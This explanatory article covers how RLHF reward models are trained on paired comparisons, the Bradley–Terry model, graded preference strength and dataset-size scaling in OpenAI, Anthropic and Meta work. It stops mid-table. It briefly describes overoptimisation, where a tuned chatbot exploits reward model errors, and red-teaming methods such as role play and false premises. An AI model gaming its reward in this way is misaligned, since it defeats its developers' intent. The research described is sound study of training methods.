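# Graded preference strength in human feedback data, and how dataset size affects reward models

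## How comparisons of chatbot answers train a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes chatbots using people's judgements of their answers. An annotator, usually a paid contractor, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use thousands of these picks to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score predicting human preference. Further training then makes the chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF as one of the methods developers now use in the final stages of training a chatbot, alongside training on example answers and on tasks with checkable results.

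In many datasets, the annotator marks both which answer is better and how much better it is, on a scale that might run from "negligibly better" to "significantly better". This grade is the preference strength. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to drop the grade before training and keep only which answer won. How much information this wastes depends on what a reward model can learn from the choices alone.

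### From two answers to a tuned chatbot

The classic method comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for training the language model GPT-3. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model-written answers per prompt, which could be a single question or a whole conversation up to that point. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair is a comparison, consisting of one prompt, two answers and a person's judgement of which is better. The training set covered about 33,000 prompts. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. The team fixed this by processing every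 pair from a prompt in one training step.

To build the reward model, the team removed the language model's last layer, which produces the next word, and had the network output one number for the prompt and answer together. Anthropic calls this a preference model in its papers. In the final step, the chatbot, called the "policy" in reinforcement learning, writes answers to prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that scored well.

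During this step, a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. The reward model learned from a limited set of answers, so its scores are less reliable on text unlike what the annotators saw. Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that without the penalty, the policy can settle on a few kinds of answer that the reward model wrongly scores high. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the score rises while quality falls.

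### One comparison, with a grade

The table shows two invented records as a graded dataset might store them.

| Prompt | Answer A | Answer B | Direction | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge? | Three or four days in a sealed container, if you chilled it soon after cooking. | About three weeks. If it smells fine, it is safe. | A | Significantly better |
| How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge? | Three or four days in a sealed container. | Three or four days in a seeled container. | A | Slightly better |

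Without the last column, both records show only that A beat B, so advice that could make someone ill counts as much as a misspelt word.

Several methods train on the grade as well as the pick. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main ones, including the margin loss of Meta's Llama 2, which requires a larger score difference for a stronger preference. The paper also proposes learning the thresholds between grades from the data. All of these methods start from the same formula for picks without grades.

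### The Bradley–Terry model

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published that formula in 1952. It works on the reward gap, the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of a person preferring the chosen answer is the logistic function of the gap, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

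Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the sound advice about rice a score of 2.4 and the dangerous advice 1.4. The gap is 1.0. Since e^(−1) is 0.368, the predicted chance that a person prefers the sound advice is 1 / 1.368, or 73%. Training then tries to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible:

loss = −ln P

For this pair the loss is −ln 0.731, or 0.31. The next table repeats the calculation for other gaps. Its last column gives the size of the loss's slope, 1 − P, which measures how strongly a training step pushes the gap wider.

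| Reward gap | Predicted chance of preference | Loss | Pull towards a wider gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2.0 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Hardly anyone would choose the three-week advice, so a prediction of 73% is too low for the rice pair, and training will widen the gap. But if the misspelling pair also had a gap of 1.0, it would have the same loss of 0.31 and the same pull of 0.27, because the calculation doesn't use the rating "significantly better".

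Scores of 102.4 and 101.4 would have given the same 73%, since the formula uses only the difference. Zhao proves that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves every prediction unchanged, even if the amount differs between prompts. A score of 2.4 therefore has no meaning on its own, and comparing answers to the same prompt cannot establish that an answer about rice scoring 2.4 is better than an answer about tax scoring 1.9. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, so they shifted the scores to make the contractors' own example answers average zero.

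The size of the gap between two answers' scores affects how the chatbot behaves. Zhao shows that, under the usual penalty, the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of producing one answer rather than another by e^(gap/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. With β at 0.5, a gap of 1.0 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by 7.4, and a gap of 2.0 multiplies them by 55. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. That is true when a developer generates several answers to one prompt and keeps the top scorer, but less true of reinforcement learning, where the gap sets how far the policy moves.

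### Reading strength from disagreement

A single pick doesn't record how strongly an annotator prefers an answer, but many picks together can be used to estimate the gap between two answers' scores. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer answer A, the best-fitting gap is ln(73/27), or about 1.0. If 95 of them do, it is about 2.9. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry formula behind these estimates by assuming that each answer has a true score, that every annotator adds a personal bias to each score and picks the answer with the higher total, and that the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, which looks like a bell curve with slightly heavier tails. Under these assumptions, a nearly even split among annotators implies a small gap between the true scores.

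*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), which describes training simulated robots and Atari game players on people's choices between short video clips, compares this method to Elo ratings in chess. The difference between two players' Elo ratings estimates how often one beats the other, just as the difference between two clips' rewards estimates how often people prefer one to the other. A reward gap of 1.0 corresponds to about 174 Elo points. People make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the choice, so the team also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted preference from ever passing 95%.

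This works well when many people judge the same pair, but preference datasets usually have one judgement per pair, so the observed frequency is either 100% or 0%. Taken alone, such a pair is best fitted by an infinite gap between the two scores. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of competing chatbots. It had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. A reward modelling dataset with N answers typically has N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores from random pairings requires at least on the order of N log N.

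The reward model computes each score from the text instead of estimating it separately, so the label on one pair also affects the scores in similar pairs. If annotators split 60–40 across thousands of pairs in which one answer is longer, the model can learn a small gap for length without seeing any pair twice. Sun and colleagues prove that a suitable neural network trained this way approaches the true preference probabilities as data grows, given assumptions about how smoothly the true scores vary.

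Even with repeated judging, how often people choose an answer can badly misrepresent how much the choice matters. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare an obvious spelling mistake with dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone rejects both, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns about the same value to correcting each. The same would happen with the two rice records. If a hundred annotators judged each pair, both votes would be nearly unanimous and the gaps would be similar, so only the grade would distinguish them. Disagreement measures how reliably people prefer an answer, which is often a decent proxy for how much they prefer it, but not when the stakes differ greatly between comparisons.

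Reward models also struggle to learn from disagreement between annotators. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Bradley–Terry models, starting from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on two datasets with several annotators per pair. Where annotators disagreed, the models still predicted a clear winner, about as clear as where they agreed. On MultiPref, one of the two datasets, a model trained on majority votes gave its favoured answer an average 79% chance on pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice, and 66% on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. Majority voting causes some of this problem because it discards the split between annotators. Training on every individual label lowered the two figures to 67% and 58%, which made the predictions less confident but also shrank the gap between clear wins and ties from 13 points to 9.

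### Accuracy and its ceiling

Reward models are usually measured by accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons (those not used in training) in which the model scores the chosen answer higher. Guessing gives 50%. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so the missing zero point doesn't affect it. Accuracy also ignores preference strength. A score gap of 0.01 in the right direction counts as correct, and an error on the three-week rice advice counts the same as an error on the misspelling.

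Disagreement among annotators limits how accurate a reward model can appear on a test set. Suppose 73% of annotators would prefer answer A, and one annotator chosen at random provides the test label. A perfect reward model, which always favours A, would be marked wrong on 27% of pairs like this.

Ouyang and colleagues' results for InstructGPT give a sense of the highest accuracy a reward model can reach. The annotators who produced their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Their reward models predicted those annotators' choices with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of annotators outside the training data with 69.6% accuracy. The models may still have had room to improve, because the rate at which two annotators agree can be lower than the maximum accuracy. If 73% of annotators prefer one answer in a pair, a model that picks that answer matches a random annotator 73% of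 the time, but two random annotators agree only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). Overall agreement of 72.6% implies a maximum accuracy of about 73% if annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, or about 84% if every pair splits in the same proportion. The true maximum is presumably somewhere between.

More careful annotators would raise the ceiling only somewhat. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, and examined a sample by hand. Differences over how long an answer should be played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while outright errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. Most of the rest also came from differences in taste, or from prompts that reasonable people read in different ways.

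For graded labels, percentage agreement is too crude. Annotators sometimes agree by luck, and "significantly better" is closer to "slightly better" than to a vote for the other answer. Weighted kappa allows for both:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The chance figure comes from how often each annotator uses each grade. In the common quadratic version, a disagreement counts as the square of its distance on the scale. If the grades run from +2 (A significantly better) through 0 (a tie) to −2 (B significantly better), marks of +2 and +1 for the rice pair count as a disagreement of 1, while marks of +2 and −2 count as 16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

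### Grading a difference and rating an answer

Preference strength can be measured by asking an annotator how much better one answer is than another, or by having them rate each answer separately and subtracting the ratings. Lambert's *Lecture 8* slides illustrate the difference with answers about Paris. An annotator might give one sentence about the city 4 out of 5 on its own, whereas in a comparison they see the single word "Paris" next to a fuller answer and choose the better one. A five-point comparison scale has a tie in the middle, but an eight-point scale has no midpoint, so the annotator must favor one answer.

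The two methods lose different information. On a 1–5 scale, both answers in the misspelling pair might get a 5, which loses the slight preference between them. A graded comparison keeps that preference but doesn't record whether both answers were good or both were dreadful. Subtracting one rating from the other loses this too, since 5 and 4 differ by the same amount as 2 and 1. Zhao thinks comparing is also easier, because a rater who can't say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still be sure which of two answers is safer. Ouyang and colleagues used both methods, training on rankings and collecting 1–7 quality ratings to evaluate the finished chatbot. With either method, the grades have an order but no fixed distances between them, so "significantly better" is not necessarily twice "slightly better", and a 5 is not necessarily five times as good as a 1.

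MultiPref and HelpSteer2 measured preference strength differently. MultiPref's annotators compared two answers and marked the winner as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues treated a difference of 1 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. Agreement between annotators, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The datasets also differ in their prompts and annotators, so these figures don't show that separate ratings are more reliable. Both are far below 1, which would be perfect agreement, so one annotator's grade of "significantly better" is weak evidence of the grade another would give.

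## The first graded comparisons and turn-by-turn dialogue data (2020–2022)

Several of the earliest large comparison datasets for language models recorded the strength of each preference. Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic had annotators mark their preferences on a scale, but trained their reward models only on which output was preferred. Their papers also measured how reward model accuracy rises with the number of comparisons. Doubling a dataset most likely added between one and two percentage points.

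### Nine grades of confidence

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. Contractors first read two summaries of a post without seeing the post itself and wrote down what they thought each meant, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the original. They then compared the summaries on a nine-point scale.

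Contractors used the scale to rate how confident they were that one summary beat the other. Confidence often rises with preference strength, but an annotator could be certain that "sealed container" beats "seeled container" and still think the difference hardly matters. The nine grades are therefore closer to a contractor's own estimate of the Bradley–Terry probability than to a measure of how much better the winner is.

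The reward model was trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which uses only the winner of each pair and ignores the grades. The team used the grades for quality control instead. Researchers labelled some of the same pairs as the contractors, and for each contractor they found the confidence level above which the contractor's labels matched theirs 80% of the time on average. The team used only comparisons above that level to choose between candidate reward models. Setting the level separately for each contractor allowed for differences in how people use the scale, since one person's 7 may mean the same as another's 9.

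The team also used these levels to test whether hesitant judgements were worth training on. Low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than confident ones did, but leaving out the low-confidence labels made the model worse. Dropping the contractors who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. This supports giving weak preferences less weight, as a scaled loss does, rather than deleting them.

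Across the training data, contractors agreed with researchers about 73% of the time and with one another 72% of the time. Taking the majority vote of three contractors raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually collected only one label per pair, because that let them cover more pairs.

Agreement also depended on which model had written the summaries. When both summaries in a pair came from the 6.7-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, two contractors agreed on 70.8% of pairs. When both came from the version tuned with human feedback, they agreed on only 60.4%, give or take about six points. The reward model also agreed with individual contractors less often, falling from 69.7% to 62.3%. A better chatbot produces pairs of responses that are harder to tell apart, so a reward model can look less accurate on newer data even if it hasn't become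 worse.

To measure the effect of dataset size, the team trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data added about 1.1 points of accuracy, and doubling the model size added about 1.8. The full eightfold increase in data, which is three doublings, therefore added roughly 3.3 points.

On a fixed budget, collecting three labels per pair instead of one would have meant a third as many pairs. Going by that trend, the smaller dataset would have lost roughly 1.7 points, which the cleaner labels would have had to offset.

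### Merged grades and half-wins in WebGPT

The following year OpenAI built WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with quoted references. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes much slower comparisons, which took about ten minutes each. Contractors marked how well the references supported each claim, rated how trustworthy the sources were, and compared the two answers on points such as coherence before giving an overall verdict. Every comparison rating had the same five options: "A much better", "A better", "Equally good", "B better" and "B much better".

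For training, the team used only the overall verdict and merged "much better" with "better". It also tried having the reward model predict some of the other annotations as a side task, but this didn't significantly improve accuracy. That result is weak evidence against the value of extra annotation in general, and it doesn't test the effect of merging the grades.

Ties stayed in the data, as soft labels of 50%. The Bradley–Terry loss needs only a small change to accept them. If t is the target probability that answer A wins, and P is the reward model's prediction, then:

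loss = −t ln P − (1 − t) ln(1 − P)

This is the ordinary loss when t = 1. If t = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the two answers have equal scores. In that case, if the model scores one answer 1.0 higher, giving it a 73% chance of being preferred, training narrows the gap with a gradient of 0.23, the difference between 0.73 and 0.50.

The team could have kept the grades it merged and used them in the same formula. For example, targets of 0.95 for "much better" and 0.65 for "better" would have moved the reward gaps towards 2.9 and 0.6. This is still possible with the published dataset, which has 19,578 comparisons, each with a number between −1 and 1 for the strength of the preference. Nakano and colleagues used only the sign of that number in their own training.

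WebGPT collected about 21,500 comparisons and used around 16,000 to train the final reward models. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 points, while doubling the reward model's size raised it by only about 0.4. In the summarisation work, model size had mattered more than data. WebGPT had a quarter as many comparisons and much larger models, up to 175 billion parameters, so adding data presumably helped more and increasing model size helped less. The tasks also differ, and no experiment separates these explanations. At ten minutes each, another 16,000 comparisons would have taken nearly 2,700 hours of work.

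### Public votes as a substitute

Anthropic looked for a cheaper source of preference data. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained the reward model on millions of pairs built from public data before training it on comparisons collected specifically for it. The public data included more and less popular answers on Stack Exchange, comments on Reddit, and Wikipedia edits that reversed suspected vandalism.

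The team then trained the models on small datasets from seven tasks, including OpenAI's summary comparisons and several sets of ethical judgements. With 500 pairs, the extra stage significantly improved the average accuracy of models above roughly a billion parameters, but smaller models didn't appear to benefit. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, but less. Public votes can thus replace some purpose-made comparisons, mostly when a developer has few such comparisons.

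The public data came as rankings, in which text A beats text B. The researchers converted each ranking into two simpler pairs: A tagged "good" beats A tagged "bad", and B tagged "bad" beats B tagged "good". The model no longer had to place A and B on a common scale, yet it learned later tasks better, which surprised some of the researchers. Its accuracy averaged about 5 points higher with 500 pairs from a later task, and 2 points higher with 5,000, than after training on the original rankings.

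Askell and colleagues suspect that learning a detailed ranking from one source hinders a model when the next source ranks things differently, because the model must first unlearn the old ranking. An experiment on artificial data appeared to support this. The result concerns rankings, but grades of strength could have the same problem. A finely spaced scale learned from one group of annotators may be a poor starting point for learning another group's.

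### One conversation, about four comparisons

Summaries and WebGPT answers are single pieces of text. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected comparisons inside live conversations, and their procedure for the helpfulness data ran as follows:

1. A worker types a message to the chatbot, such as a question about storing cooked rice.
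2. Two answers appear, written by the same model or by two different ones.
3. The worker picks the more helpful and honest answer and marks how strong the preference is.
4. The conversation continues from the chosen answer. The worker might now ask whether the rice can go in the freezer, and two new answers appear.

A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. The prompt for each is the whole conversation up to that point, which always begins and ends with a message from the worker. If each message counts as a turn, the first four prompts are one, three, five and seven turns long. The reward model takes this history as input but learns to score only the final answer. A worker who realises at the fourth comparison that the first answer was misleading has no way to record it.

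Comparisons from one conversation also share a worker, a subject and much of their text, so four of them contain less variety than four from separate conversations. The InstructGPT team had a similar problem with pairs drawn from a single ranking, whose overlap led to overfitting.

Most of the workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and the rest from the freelancing site Upwork. Early on, about 20 people produced some 80% of the data, so the grades in such a dataset largely reflect how those few people used the buttons. Anthropic decided whom to keep by reading their conversations for sophistication and variety, assuming that people who write well also judge well, rather than by checking how often their choices matched the researchers' own.

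### Conversations that go downhill

Anthropic collected a second dataset by red-teaming, in which workers deliberately tried to draw harmful answers from a model. At each step they picked the more harmful of two answers, and the conversation continued from that one. For a reward model that should favour harmless answers, the answer the worker did not pick is the better one.

Conversations in the helpfulness dataset tend to improve as they go on, because the worker keeps the better answer each time, while those in the red-teaming dataset tend to get worse. By the third or fourth comparison, a red-teamed chatbot may already have agreed to help plan a bank robbery, and the worker then chooses between two ways of continuing. The red-teaming data therefore contains many examples of bad behaviour but few of good replies.

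Anthropic chose this design so that workers could fully trick the models, which suited its other research. Bai and colleagues came to believe that the design had made it harder to train a chatbot that was both helpful and harmless. They advised others to let conversations continue from the better answer.

The two kinds of data also conflicted when the team trained reward models on them. A model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did far worse than chance on the red-teaming ones, and vice versa. Training on a mixture fixed this, and large models handled the mixture better. When the researchers multiplied the loss on harmlessness data by ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest model, with 13 million parameters, and by 1.5% in their largest, with 52 billion. They applied these weights to whole datasets, so a strong preference counted as much as a mild one within each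 dataset.

### Dropping the weakest grade

The buttons for recording a choice ran from A to B and got smaller towards the middle. The instructions told workers to use the small A or small B if the two answers were equally helpful or unhelpful, and especially if both had serious problems. The middle of the scale therefore served as a tie.

Anthropic removed every comparison with the weakest preference grade, treated the rest as wins of equal weight, and included no ties. Its instructions give part of the reason, which was to avoid teaching the chatbot bad behaviour. For example, if two answers both invent a website, neither should be rewarded. The filter only partly solved this problem, because a pair of very bad answers would have stayed in the data if a worker strongly preferred one of them.

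OpenAI had found with its summaries that accuracy fell when it deleted labels that annotators were hesitant about. Anthropic's filter was narrower and removed only the lowest grade, so its choice doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's finding.

Removing near-ties also changes the size of the reward gaps. Suppose workers judge 100 similar pairs and favour one kind of answer in 73 of them. The best-fitting gap is 1.0. If 30 of those judgements carry the weakest grade and split evenly, removing them leaves a count of 58 to 12, or 83%, and the best-fitting gap rises to about 1.6. The reward model then predicts preferences more confidently. Its measured accuracy would also rise, because the same filter removes the hardest pairs from the test set.

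Preference strength affected Anthropic's reward models through a single cutoff at the bottom of the scale, and the grades above it had no influence.

### The size of the dataset

Anthropic gathered the data in three batches, and better models wrote the answers in each.

| Batch | Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A 52-billion-parameter language model trained to imitate a helpful assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
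| Rejection sampling | The same model, with a reward model choosing the best of several answers, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Chatbots tuned by reinforcement learning and updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 118,000 | 44,000 |

The 162,000 comparisons come from about 40,000 conversations, with about four comparisons each. Most of the experiments used the first two batches, which the paper calls the static dataset, because the team was still collecting the online batch when it ran those experiments.

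During the online phase, workers hired through Upwork could also rewrite an answer. Anthropic then recorded the rewrite as preferred to the original, instead of recording the worker's choice between the two model answers. This affected less than 10% of the online data. No one compared the rewrite with the original, so the label is correct only if the edit improved the answer.

### How well the workers and the reward models agreed

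When Bai and colleagues at Anthropic labelled about 320 test comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time. OpenAI's researchers had agreed with their contractors about 73% of the time on the summarisation data. Bai and colleagues suspect their sample was unusually hard, since the reward models were several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

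Open-ended conversation made the usual checks unreliable, because workers who raised difficult subjects got lower agreement scores however careful they were, and the models kept changing while they worked. Workers also checked facts poorly. They often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, though the researchers call such links one of the simplest possible lies to expose.

A reward model's accuracy can exceed the 63% agreement rate. The model learns to predict the workers' choices, and its predictions matched those choices more often than the researchers' judgments did. The largest reward model also matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the workers did. A likely reason is that training on many thousands of choices averages out some of the mistakes and quirks of individual workers.

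The reward models were somewhat more accurate on the first exchange of a conversation, and their accuracy was nearly constant after that, even though later exchanges had longer prompts and more ways for an answer to go wrong. The conversations were fairly short, though, and most of these reward models could process no more than 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once.

The team also checked calibration, meaning whether the predicted probabilities match how often people choose each answer. At a reward gap of 1.0, for example, people should choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. The predictions of reward models trained only on helpfulness data matched people's choices very closely. Models trained on both kinds of data were slightly underconfident, so people chose the higher-scoring answer a little more often than predicted.

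Good calibration matters because reinforcement learning depends on the size of the gaps between reward scores. If a reward model is well calibrated, it can learn sensible gaps from labels that record only which answer won, although calibration measures how often workers prefer an answer, not how strongly. These checks also used data without near-ties, so the models may have been overconfident about pairs that workers would have found hard to separate.

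Accuracy was lower when both answers in a pair had high scores. Two high-scoring answers usually have similar scores, which makes errors more likely, and the dataset contained fewer very good answers to learn from. Telling two sophisticated answers apart may also require more ability than the models had.

Large gaps are also suspect because gaps add up. If answer A leads B by 2 points and B leads C by 2, A must lead C by 4, which implies that people would choose A over C 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues expected the true lead to be smaller, even if both 2-point gaps were accurate. A model that gives each answer a single score cannot represent this. Bai and colleagues offer this limitation and overoptimisation as two reasons why, during reinforcement learning, the scores overestimated how much workers would like the tuned chatbot.

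### What doubling the data was worth

For the helpfulness part of the static dataset, the team summarised the effect of size in a formula:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. With 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons, both logarithms are zero and the predicted accuracy is 72%.

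The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, and the choice of base changes the estimated gain from more data by more than a factor of two. It is probably the natural logarithm, which machine learning papers usually write as "log", as Askell and colleagues do in their version of the Bradley–Terry loss. In that case, doubling the data adds 0.015 × 0.693, or about 1.0 percentage point. With base 10, it adds 0.015 × 0.301, or about 0.45 percentage points.

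| Growth in comparisons | Gain if the logarithm is natural | Gain if it is base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.0 points | 0.45 points |
| Tenfold | 3.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Hundredfold | 6.9 points | 3.0 points |

Raising accuracy from 72% to 77% by adding data alone would take about 2.2 million comparisons on the first reading and over 170 million on the second. Both figures extrapolate the formula far beyond the data it is based on. The formula also can't hold indefinitely, because a logarithm grows without limit, while disagreement among workers keeps accuracy below some ceiling.

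Each model went through the data once at a fixed learning rate, so its accuracy halfway through showed what half the data would have achieved with the same settings. This let the team draw the curve without a separate training run for every dataset size, although tuning the settings for each size might have given a somewhat different slope.

The next table sets the three measurements side by side, with the natural logarithm assumed for Anthropic's.

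| Study | Comparisons | Reward model parameters | Gain from doubling the data | Gain from doubling the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | 8,000 to 64,000 | 160 million to 13 billion | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Nakano and colleagues, answers with references | Up to about 16,000 | 760 million to 175 billion | 1.8 points | 0.4 points |
| Bai and colleagues, helpfulness conversations | Up to about 90,000 | 13 million to 52 billion | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |

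The gains from data are fairly close, considering how much the tasks differ, but they aren't strictly comparable. Anthropic's reward models had already trained on public rankings, from which they could learn some of what they would otherwise learn from the first few thousand comparisons. Anthropic had also removed near-ties from its data, whereas WebGPT's data included them. The gains from model size differ much more, by a factor of more than four.

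Anthropic's formula no longer fit when the team trained the same series of models on OpenAI's summary comparisons. Accuracy did not follow a simple trend, and the models' behaviour changed fairly sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. The mixture of helpfulness and red-teaming data also gave less regular curves than either kind alone.

Bai and colleagues suggest that the break may have arisen because a model with 6 billion parameters wrote the summaries. OpenAI's records make that doubtful. They list a 6.7-billion-parameter model as the source of at least one summary in fewer than a tenth of the roughly 65,000 comparisons behind OpenAI's final reward models. Most of the other summaries came from models with 1.3 billion parameters or fewer, or from the Reddit users. Without a better explanation for the break, no one could tell in advance which datasets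 would follow the formula. Meta later added public comparisons from both OpenAI and Anthropic to its own for Llama 2, and had to measure the curve again on its own data.

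## How Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons were collected (2023)

In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, a family of downloadable language models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, along with versions tuned for conversation called Llama 2-Chat. To train the reward models for Llama 2-Chat, Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, almost nine times the 162,000 that Anthropic had gathered for its assistant. Each comparison included a grade for how strongly the annotator preferred one response, and Meta used these grades in training.

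Meta first paid annotators to write example answers. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team then checked 180 examples by hand and was surprised to find that the tuned model's answers were often as good as the human ones. Meta stopped at 27,540 written examples and moved its annotation effort to comparisons.

### One prompt, two answers, four grades

Each comparison followed the same steps:

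1. An annotator writes a prompt.
2. Two answers appear. They come from two different variants of the model, and Meta varies the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words.
3. The annotator must choose one answer, following written criteria.
4. The annotator grades the choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure".

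Annotators choose from four grades in each direction, which gives them eight options and no way to record a tie. The bottom grade records two different opinions in the same way. "Negligibly better" means that the answers hardly differ, as with "sealed container" and "seeled container". "Unsure" means that the annotator can't tell which answer is better, which could happen with two answers about tax law even if one is badly wrong.

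Meta chose pairs over other formats mainly to get as many different prompts as possible. Ranking several answers, as InstructGPT's contractors did, yields many comparisons from one prompt. With pairs, each comparison needs a new prompt or a new point in a conversation, which means more writing per comparison. Touvron and colleagues didn't test the alternatives and left them for future work.

Meta had the same person write the prompt and judge the answers. Lambert lists this as an open question in collecting preference data, because annotators who put their opinions into a prompt may favour the answer that agrees with them. Giving the two jobs to different people would make live conversations impractical, since a conversation can't continue until someone has picked an answer. Lambert describes continuing from the chosen answer as the traditional approach, and Anthropic's interface worked that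 way. In describing its procedure, Meta doesn't specify which answer the conversation continued from.

### Separate collections for helpfulness and safety

Meta collected comparisons for helpfulness and safety separately so that each group of annotators could follow its own guidelines. The two aims can conflict. For example, detailed instructions for making a bomb fulfil the user's request but are unsafe.

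For the safety collection, annotators wrote prompts designed to draw out unsafe answers. Meta's instructions combined a type of risk with a style of attack. The three risk categories were crime, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine or money. The attacks included false premises, role play, deliberate misspellings and languages other than English. Annotators then chose the safer answer. Under the guidelines, a good answer dealt with any immediate danger first, then explained the risks, and then added further information if possible. Anthropic's red-teamers had instead picked the more harmful answer at each step.

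The safety comparisons also carried a label showing which of the answers were safe.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Share of the safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 18% |
| Safe | Safe | 47% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 35% |

In 82% of these comparisons, both answers had the same safety label, so the choice presumably depended on finer points, such as how well the chatbot explained a refusal. In the 35% of comparisons where both answers were unsafe, the chatbot should not have given even the "better" answer, and only the safety label shows this.

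The fourth combination, an unsafe answer chosen over a safe one, is missing because Meta excluded every such case. Touvron and colleagues explain that they believe people will also prefer safer answers. They don't report how many comparisons this removed, and the three percentages describe only the data that remained. If an annotator preferred a useful but unsafe answer to a curt refusal, Meta would have excluded that comparison.

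Meta doesn't report how many of the 1.4 million comparisons were for helpfulness and how many were for safety. One of its safety-tuning experiments used about 0.9 million helpfulness samples and 0.1 million safety samples, which suggests that helpfulness made up most of the data.

### Fourteen weekly batches

The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches. The table shows six of them.

| Batch | Comparisons | Turns per dialogue | Tokens per example | Tokens per answer |
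|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 547 | 159 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 3.9 | 653 | 183 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 3.9 | 662 | 210 |
| 9 | 127,235 | 3.6 | 675 | 215 |
| 12 | 181,293 | 3.9 | 817 | 251 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 4.3 | 1,008 | 259 |
| All 14 | 1,418,091 | 3.9 | 799 | 234 |

Meta counts a person's message and the chatbot's reply together as one turn, so 3.9 turns is nearly eight messages. An "example" is the whole conversation so far plus one of the two answers.

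The batches grew 45-fold because Meta brought in more annotators and the existing ones got faster with practice, so most of the data comes from late in the project. The first seven batches hold a fifth of the comparisons, and the last three hold 45%. Batch 12 is larger than Anthropic's whole dataset.

Examples also became much longer over the project, and longer answers probably account for much of the growth, since the average answer went from 159 tokens to 259. Touvron and colleagues attribute the growth to a deliberate effort to collect more conversations with several turns, but that explanation fits only the later batches, where the average rose from 3.6 turns in batch 9 to 4.3 in batch 14. The first batch averaged 4.4 turns, yet its examples were little more than half as long as those in batch 14. By then, an average example would almost have filled the 1,024 tokens that most of Anthropic's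 reward models could process.

### How the data compared with public datasets

Meta set its own collection beside the public datasets that it also used for training.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Turns per dialogue | Tokens per example | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
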